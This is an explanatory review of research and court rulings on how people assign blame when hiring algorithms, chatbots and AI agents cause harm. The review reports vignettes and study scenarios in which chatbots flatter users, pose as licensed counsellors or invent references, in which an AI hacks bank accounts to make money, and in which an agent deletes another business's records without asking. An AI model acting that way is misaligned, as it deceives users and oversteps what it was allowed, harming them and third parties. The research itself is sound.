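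Joo's results also depend on how she measured responsibility, as she recognises. When the shares must total 100 percent, a larger share for the AI means a smaller share for somebody else. A participant who was as angry with the company as before, but now also angry with Tony, would have to lower the company's figure. Both experiments support the claim that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it, which is relevant to chatbots with names and personalities. Only the experiment with a fixed total suggests that people also blame the company less.

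A fixed total is partly realistic, because courts sometimes divide damages this way, as in Kaley's case, but they cannot order software to pay a share. Even with Tony in the story, participants gave the company more than twice the AI's share, and they gave the humans and institutions together about 90 percent of the total.

### "AI", "algorithms" and advice

Bigman calls SigmaEvalu8 both an "algorithm" and a "self-learning AI system", and these names may affect people differently. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, 286 people forecast students' grades over 12 rounds with help from a computer system. Half were told it was an algorithmic system, and half that it was an AI system. Both groups received the same forecasts, which were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when the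 system was wrong by more than 20 percent.

After the mistake, trust in the system averaged 67 out of 100 when it was called AI and 57 when it was called algorithmic. People thought the algorithmic system was more likely to repeat its mistake, apparently because they expected an AI to learn. An experiment with share prices gave a similar result. With cryptocurrencies, which are harder to predict, the difference was not significant. In the last experiment, an explanation of the error helped people regain trust faster when the system was called algorithmic, but made no difference when it was called AI.

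These experiments measure trust in a forecast, not blame for wrongdoing. The participants also read a description of how each system worked, so the words alone may not have caused the difference. Still, the results suggest that studies of hiring may be hard to compare if they use different terms for the software. Candrian and Scherer mention two earlier studies of software that evaluates applicants. In the one that used the term "algorithm", people preferred a human manager, and in the one that used "AI", they preferred the AI. An employer could exploit this by calling a fixed scoring rule AI, in the hope that people will expect it to improve.

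Often the software only advises, and a manager makes the final decision. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from MIT IDE, describes experiments on racial bias in hiring, university admissions, courts and healthcare. Participants held a biased decision-maker less responsible if she had received input from an AI, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate at such tasks. But a human adviser reduced the responsibility they assigned her by about as much, so part of the effect may come from having any adviser at all. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

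*Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?* (Poznań University of Economics and Business) describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers decided whether to use sensitive personal information about candidates to make recruitment more effective. The managers took more responsibility for possible ethical violations when an algorithm, rather than the human-resources department, had recommended using the information. This may be because they could share the blame with a colleague but not with a program. If so, managers might feel fully responsible for decisions that the public partly excuses.

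### Does responsibility move up the hierarchy?

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest set of comparisons between people and machines. Almost 6,000 Americans read dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. Consistent with Bigman's results, participants judged people more harshly than machines for biased decisions about hiring, admissions and promotion, and gave people more credit for correcting them.

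Hidalgo and his co-authors explain this with a general rule that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A biased recruiter seems to have a bad motive, while a biased program has only produced a bad result. The pattern is reversed in accidents, where people readily excuse a driver who meant no harm but are less forgiving of a self-driving car, because they judge it by the harm it caused. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* adds that people tend to compare AI with perfection instead of with a human in the same situation. The outrage deficit may therefore be limited to wrongs such as discrimination, in which motives matter a great deal.

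Hidalgo and his co-authors also found that handing work to AI tends to "centralize responsibility up the chain of command". This seems to contradict the idea that an algorithm protects the company. People can blame an employee for her own mistake, but they hold whoever is in charge responsible for a machine's. But the finding comes from scenarios about creative industries, so it may not apply to hiring.

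Even if it does, both findings could be true. Suppose people assign 80 units of blame for AeonTech's discrimination when it is caused by a specialist, 40 to her and 40 to the company. When it is caused by a program, they assign only 60 units because they see less prejudice, but 10 go to the program and 50 to the company. The company then receives more blame even though the total is lower.

This would fit the study in which participants ended up at least as outraged at AeonTech when it used the program as when it used the specialist. It would not fit the lower ratings of legal liability or the comparison of two companies, in which participants judged the one with the algorithm slightly less negatively. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask the same people how much blame there is in total and how much of it each party deserves.

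### What the vignettes leave out

Joo gave participants a list of parties they could blame, including the government and the programmer, but people on social media have no such list. In *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023) read 1,342 tweets about incidents that included Amazon's hiring tool, the A-level grades, a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber and, for comparison, some incidents without AI. In 563 of the tweets, the writer held someone or something responsible. The algorithm received 28 percent of the blame, companies 13 percent and governments 12 percent.

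Only 44 of the 563 tweets were about developers, although participants in Joo's first study gave the programmer the largest share of responsibility. Perhaps people seldom think of programmers until a researcher mentions them. Joo's participants held the algorithm much less responsible than Twitter users did, who named it more often than any other target. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Joo's participants divided responsibility for each incident, while Franklin and his co-authors counted the targets that people named. The Twitter percentages also combine tweets about very different events, so they don't show whom people blamed for Amazon's tool.

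Twitter users also blamed culprits that the experiments did not offer. About 11 percent of the blame went to what the researchers call the system around the main parties, which people criticised as unfair. Some of these complaints may express the means-of-control framing, which is hard to find in the experiments because a participant who reads about one biased company has little reason to mention inequality in general. People blamed the data in a few tweets. But the tweets give some support to Bigman's theory. People mentioned bias more often when discussing incidents without AI, and Franklin and his co-authors suggest that Twitter users may see bias as a culpable act in a human but as more statistical in a machine.

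A vignette also captures only a first reaction. Tweets about A-level grades focused less on the algorithm and more on Ofqual and ministers as people learned who had approved it. Participants who read about AeonTech never find out who bought SigmaEvalu8, whether anyone tested it on women's applications, or whether the managers noticed that they were hiring only men. The company neither apologises nor claims that the program acted by itself. Information about the programmers was enough to bring the outrage back, so such details could easily change the result.

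Finally, nearly all of the participants judged a wrong done to somebody else. Bigman and colleagues say that the people a program discriminates against may react differently, and the weaker deficit among British women is a hint that they might. The researchers also told participants about the discrimination at the start, whereas a rejected applicant, like a courier whose account has been closed, seldom knows about it. She gets a short email saying that the company has chosen other candidates, with no mention that a program gave her two stars and a man with the same qualifications four.

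## Chatbots and AI agents

People who use a chatbot deal with the software directly, whereas a rejected applicant may never find out that a program scored her. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language. AI agents also carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a flight or repairing a website. Most chatbots and agents now run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

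### Why people speak of chatbots as agents

Unlike a surge fare or a feed, a chatbot writes "I", apologises for mistakes and refers back to what the user told it earlier. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that older websites manipulate people through layout, such as a hidden opt-out button, while chatbots can do it through tone, agreement and confident advice. Users may then respond to a suggestion as if it came from a person. Researchers call this tendency the ELIZA effect, after a simple program from the 1960s whose users credited it with understanding.

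An agent can also do things its user did not ask for. For example, it might delete old files when the user only told it to fix a slow website. The deletion looks like a decision, and nobody at the company made it. The independent-agent framing is therefore closer to the truth here than in the case of Marta, the courier whose account closed because of a limit that managers had set. But the framing still leaves out the company's earlier choices, such as whether the agent has to ask before it deletes anything.

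A product's name may also affect whom people blame. Someone who says "Uber charged me double" is accusing a company, whether or not they have thought about who sets the fare, while someone who says "ChatGPT lied to me" mentions the product but not its maker, OpenAI.

### Tweets after ChatGPT's launch

In *ChatGPT says no*, Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2024) studied how people on Twitter wrote about ChatGPT. They collected 88,058 English tweets from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot, to 6 March 2023. Searching for "ChatGPT" alone returned more than three million results for a single day, so they searched for phrases such as "chatgpt algorithm", "chatgpt model" and "chatgpt @openai".

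As in their work on the NHS COVID-19 app, the researchers looked at grammar. They found 15,625 phrases in which a verb came straight after "ChatGPT" or just before "by ChatGPT". ChatGPT was the subject of an active construction in 15,115 of them. The researchers set aside about 1,500 of these because the wording played down ChatGPT's role, as in "ChatGPT has been trained". The rest, 87 percent of all the phrases, presented ChatGPT as a social actor that creates things, informs people or influences them.

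People tweeted that ChatGPT explains, knows and gets things wrong. In January they wrote that it "passed" exams, and by February and March that it "confirmed" facts and "announced" news. One tweet read, "ChatGPT announces a paid model for $20/month", which credited ChatGPT with OpenAI's decision to charge for the service. Others wrote that ChatGPT "was trained" on some body of text, without mentioning that OpenAI had trained it.

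Little of this is blame. Many of the tweets were admiring, and someone who complained that ChatGPT "makes up fictitious titles of books" may only have been warning other users. Heaton and colleagues think that some negative tweets imply blame, but add that the discussion was perhaps too recent to show long-term effects.

The study also can't show that conversation makes people more likely to talk this way. The same group had found an even higher figure, 97 percent, for the NHS app, which does not converse. The two figures are hard to compare because the researchers may not have discounted weak phrases in the same way. The verbs differ more clearly. The app was mostly said to work, inform people and give them instructions, while ChatGPT was also said to write scripts and explain algorithms.

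### Who is responsible for a manipulative chatbot

Shi and colleagues asked people directly whom they held responsible. They interviewed 34 people aged 19 to 29 who had each used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered 11 scenarios adapted from real incidents. In every scenario, a user wrote to a chatbot, and the participant compared two possible replies, one of which used a manipulative tactic. The interviewer did not disclose this in advance.

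In one scenario, the user asks what colour of light will help her sleep, and the manipulative reply includes a list of lamps with prices. In another, the user says he has stopped taking his medication, and the chatbot tells him it is proud of him. In other scenarios, the chatbot poses as a licensed counsellor, invents academic references, or tells a user who has asked it not to flatter him that his IQ is probably in the top 2 percent.

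The study reports that a large portion of participants blamed the company or its developers. It gives counts for individual scenarios but not totals for all 11.

| What the chatbot did | Blamed the company | Blamed the model | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Invented references | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| Flattered the user about his IQ | not given | not given | 6 |

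Two people blamed nobody for the fake counsellor. The difference between the first two rows may come from how deliberate the behaviour looked. A chatbot that gives a licence number seems to be playing a role somebody wrote for it, while invented references look more like a malfunction. One participant who blamed the company thought it had intentionally made the model behave this way. Another, who blamed the model, said it "might have bias".

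People who blamed the user thought he should have been more sceptical. One said that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. This is harsh on someone who had explicitly asked for honesty, though he could have questioned whether a chatbot could know his IQ.

Earlier studies of manipulative websites found that users overwhelmingly blamed the company, because somebody must have designed a hidden button. With chatbots, the company's role is harder to see. Shi and colleagues explain that flattery can arise without anyone intending it. During training, people rate the model's replies, and a second program learns from these ratings which replies to reward. If the raters favour replies that praise them, the chatbot learns to flatter. The company still chooses what to reward, even though it doesn't write the replies, much as a social media company chooses how much comments count when ranking posts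 in a feed. Shi and colleagues do not ascribe intent to the model, and they argue that human organisations should be held accountable.

Disclaimers made it less clear who was responsible. Many chatbots display a notice that their answers may be wrong. One participant held both the model and the company responsible, but added that "the disclaimer puts the company in a grey area". The notice gives users a reason to check, so a user who doesn't check seems partly at fault. But it also shows that the company knows about the errors and offers the product anyway. Disclaimers also warn about some problems better than others. A notice that answers may be wrong might lead a user to look up a reference, but it doesn't warn her that the chatbot may praise her to keep her talking.

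The participants were young, frequent users, many of them students of computing or design, and the conversations they judged did not involve anyone they knew. When a participant saw nothing manipulative in either reply, the interviewer explained the tactic before continuing, which may have encouraged some people to look for someone to blame. This practice may also explain why the study's figures for how often people noticed the manipulation disagree. The study reports 83 percent overall, but also an average of about 7.5 scenarios out of 11, or 68 percent.

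### A harmless goal and a harmful method

An agent can do harm even when its user intends none. Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments on this subject. In the simplest, 50 people read about a user who tells an AI to make money, and the AI chooses to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause and the user at 42. For blame, the ratings were 78 and 45. Participants also thought the AI was better able than the user to foresee the losses.

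The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the hacking and intended the harm, the ratings reversed, and the user received far more blame than the AI. In another version, the AI chose the goal as well as the method. It worked out that money would give it more influence over society, then hacked the banks. Participants rated its blame at 73, almost the same as when it had chosen only the method. They apparently cared whether the AI had chosen the crime, but not whether it had also chosen the goal.

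In the third experiment, the AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out. The table shows the blame ratings alongside those from the second experiment.

| What happened | Person's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hacking, person does it | 87 | 57 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

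When a person and an AI had both knowingly taken part in the crime, participants blamed the person more, whichever role the person had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order. When only one of them had chosen the crime, participants mostly blamed that one. But an AI that chose hacking got 20 points less blame than a person who did the same. A person who had only asked the AI for money got 50 points of blame, about twice as much as an AI that had only asked a person. Participants may have expected the user to supervise the AI.

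None of these versions mentions the company that made the AI. Only the fourth experiment, with about 160 participants, included a developer who could be blamed. In one of its two versions, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. The user then ordered the hacking. In the other version, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised.

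Participants judged the developer about the same whether it had ignored the tests or never run them. When the user was malicious, they blamed the user most but thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm. When the AI had chosen the method, they rated the developer and the AI as similar causes of the harm but blamed the AI more.

Adding the developer mainly lowered the user's ratings, so people don't seem to blame the AI merely because the story mentions no company. This is some evidence against the idea that people who call a machine guilty are just complaining about its maker.

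The last experiment divided the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame rating fell from 50 to 28, even though participants rated each party separately and the ratings did not have to add up to 100. Describing an AI as several components may therefore make the user look less guilty, even if he did the same thing.

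### When jurors cannot blame the machine

A court cannot make an AI pay damages, because the law does not recognise it as a person. Jurors who think the AI was at fault have to assign its share to someone else or drop it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice using 199 American participants recruited through Prolific. Each judged two of four invented lawsuits in which a victim had lost $100,000 and sued both the user of an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

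- *Fake kidnapping.* A fan clones an influencer's voice with several programs, one of them an AI, and posts recordings in which she begs for help. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her.
- *Weight-loss plan.* A man gives his friend a diet written by an AI, with its warning to people with kidney conditions, and adds his own advice to fast. The friend has a kidney condition, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital because of the fasting.
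- *Leaked manuscript.* An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI for feedback. The company trains the AI on users' uploads unless they opt out, other people retrieve long excerpts, and the author loses his book deal.
- *Data loss.* A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website. To free up space on a shared server, it deletes the records of his neighbour's electronics shop without asking. The neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups.

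The participants first learned that, in law, a person is at fault if they acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and the harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the company, the user and the AI.

Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI in about 40 percent of judgments on the manuscript and 37 percent on the deleted data, but in only 16 percent on the kidnapping and 10 percent on the diet, where the AI's maker had not contributed to the harm. One person assigned 65 percent of the fault for deleting the shop's records to the AI and none to the company, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". According to the case materials, however, the company could easily have made the AI ask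 for permission first.

These participants were much less willing to fault the AI than Carro and Lagnado's were to blame it. They had just learned a legal test, they could fault the company instead, and the AI in their cases had not committed a crime. Participants who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they use in daily life gave the AI in the cases only slightly more fault, and the difference could have been due to chance.

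Next, participants learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. Participants had faulted the AI in 97 of the judgments that passed the checks. In 26 of these, they moved all or nearly all of the AI's share to the company. In the other 71 (73 percent), a noticeable part went to the user (31), the victim (23) or both (17). Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage.

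### What the victim loses

Three participants first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, giving 10 percent to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15 percent differently. The last two columns show how much of his $100,000 the author could recover under two common rules: a victim's own share of the fault reduces his compensation by the same percentage, and each defendant pays only for its own share.

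| Second division of fault | Author | Company | Editor | Author recovers if both can pay | Author recovers if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All shares rise in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Author and editor take more | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The participant in the third row more than doubled the author's share and lowered the company's, although the only change to the case was that the AI could no longer be at fault. If the editor has no money, this division leaves the author $25,000 worse off than the first.

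The second row is harder to criticise. If jurors remove the AI and keep the other three shares in the same proportion to one another, all three rise. American courts often reallocate shares this way when one defendant is bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted only the judgments in which the victim's or user's share rose more than proportionally. These make up 27 percent, compared with 73 percent by the wider measure. Which figure is better depends on whether the company should answer for everything its AI does.

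Some states have harsher rules, under which a small change in the victim's share of the fault can have a large effect. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, so the author would get nothing in any of the three rows. If a juror first thought him blameless and then gave him 1 percent of the fault, he would lose the full $100,000. Other states bar recovery for a victim with half the fault or more, so a victim whose share rises from 45 to 50 percent loses $55,000.

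Another rule, joint and several liability, lets the victim collect everything he is owed from any defendant who is partly at fault. The author in the third row could then recover $75,000 from the company even if the editor had no money. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, though they concede that it could burden small developers. The rule would protect victims when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 judgments.

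One worry about such a rule is that jurors might invent fault to make a rich company pay. In the last phase, the researchers explained two liability rules to each participant and provided a calculator that showed the resulting payments. Participants who learned about a rule with a sharp threshold crossed it in the victim's favour about 4 percentage points more often. One raised the company's fault from 10 to 51 percent, the level at which it would have to pay for the user as well. This participant assumed that the company had assured the editor his data would be safe, although the case description did not mention this. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent and called it "a small adjustment". Nobody who crossed a threshold and explained the change mentioned the payments.

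The study did not measure what victims would receive on average. Its participants all had university degrees, and they decided alone, without hearing lawyers or arguing with other jurors. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with its removal. Still, the study shows why it can matter that people blame an AI. They may not intend to favour the company, but if the AI is later removed and they divide the fault again, they may not assign its share to the company.

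### Air Canada's chatbot

In two well-known rulings, the company could not pass responsibility to the machine or to the person who had read its answer. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the site where the airline stated that it did not reduce fares after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

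In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". This was Rivers's summary of what the argument implied, though people often attribute the idea to Air Canada.

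Rivers decided that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it clearly rejects the defence that the chatbot was an independent agent.

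### Google's AI summaries

The German ruling concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers in a Munich media group to scams and dubious subscriptions. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies. *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that Google did not correct the summaries even after the publishers sent a formal demand to stop.

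Google argued that users generally know AI answers may be inaccurate and are responsible for checking them. The company also says its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). If so, Google would be closer to a distributor of inaccurate information than to its author.

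In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the Munich court rejected the argument about checking and treated the summaries as Google's own content. It found that the AI had made independent, substantive claims about the publishers. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the falsehood was fairly ordinary, but that holding Google directly liable for it was unusual. Search engines have usually had weaker duties for the pages they list because other people wrote them. PPC Land describes the judgment as the first in Germany to hold Google directly responsible for defamation in AI Overviews.

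The court also decided that free speech protections do not cover the summaries, because they are the product of an algorithm and not a person's opinion, according to Security Management, a trade magazine. Google is therefore responsible for the summaries as its own words, but it can't defend them as its opinion. These two positions are compatible, because a company can be responsible for what its machine produces without agreeing with it.

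Air Canada and Google both pointed to something the reader could have checked. This argument was stronger for Air Canada, since Moffatt had the link in front of him and only his own money was at stake. In the German case, the summaries harmed the publishers, not the people who read them. A disclaimer might lead a careful reader to look further, but the publishers could not make anyone do so. Disclaimers left one of Shi's participants unsure about the company's responsibility, but they did not help Google in court.

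The Munich judgment is less settled than the Canadian one. The court granted an interim injunction ordering Google not to repeat the claims, and Google announced that it would appeal.

### Are AI agents autonomous?

Air Canada's chatbot and Google's summaries only produced text. Agents can do much more, and Nguyen and colleagues mention that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems in 2026. Researchers disagree about how far to describe such agents as autonomous decision-makers.

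Carro and Lagnado treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They adopt a definition of agents as systems that pursue goals in many areas with limited outside control. In their story, the AI makes a decision when it picks hacking as the way to earn money. Hilbert instead emphasises that people set a system's objectives, and he thinks no existing system can fully escape those objectives.

The two views are partly compatible, since a system can choose a method without choosing its purpose. But the word "autonomous" can suggest that the system chose both, which makes there seem to be a responsibility gap even when a company trained the agent, sold it and could have limited what it could do.

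The law can hold the company responsible whichever description is right. Courts could treat an agent like an employee, who makes her own choices but whose employer is liable for them. This is one of two approaches that Nguyen and colleagues discuss. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to her employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. Under such a rule, a company would not reduce its liability by arguing that its agent acted on its own.

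Courts could also treat the agent as a product, and then nobody would have to decide whether it makes choices. European Union rules for products released on or after 9 December 2026 cover software, including AI, and make companies liable for defects without proof of negligence. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them.

How a company describes its AI may matter more to jurors. One of Nguyen's participants gave the AI part of the fault because it had "some" latitude. Another, who read the same case, gave it a small share for revealing the manuscript, but thought it was up to the company to teach it not to. A company that advertises its agent as autonomous might lead more people to reason like the first participant, but the study did not test this, since all participants read the same description of the AI.

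In May 2026, Colorado passed a law that applies to discrimination claims over important decisions materially influenced by automated systems. Courts must divide the fault among a system's developers and deployers according to how much each contributed, with no share for the system itself. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
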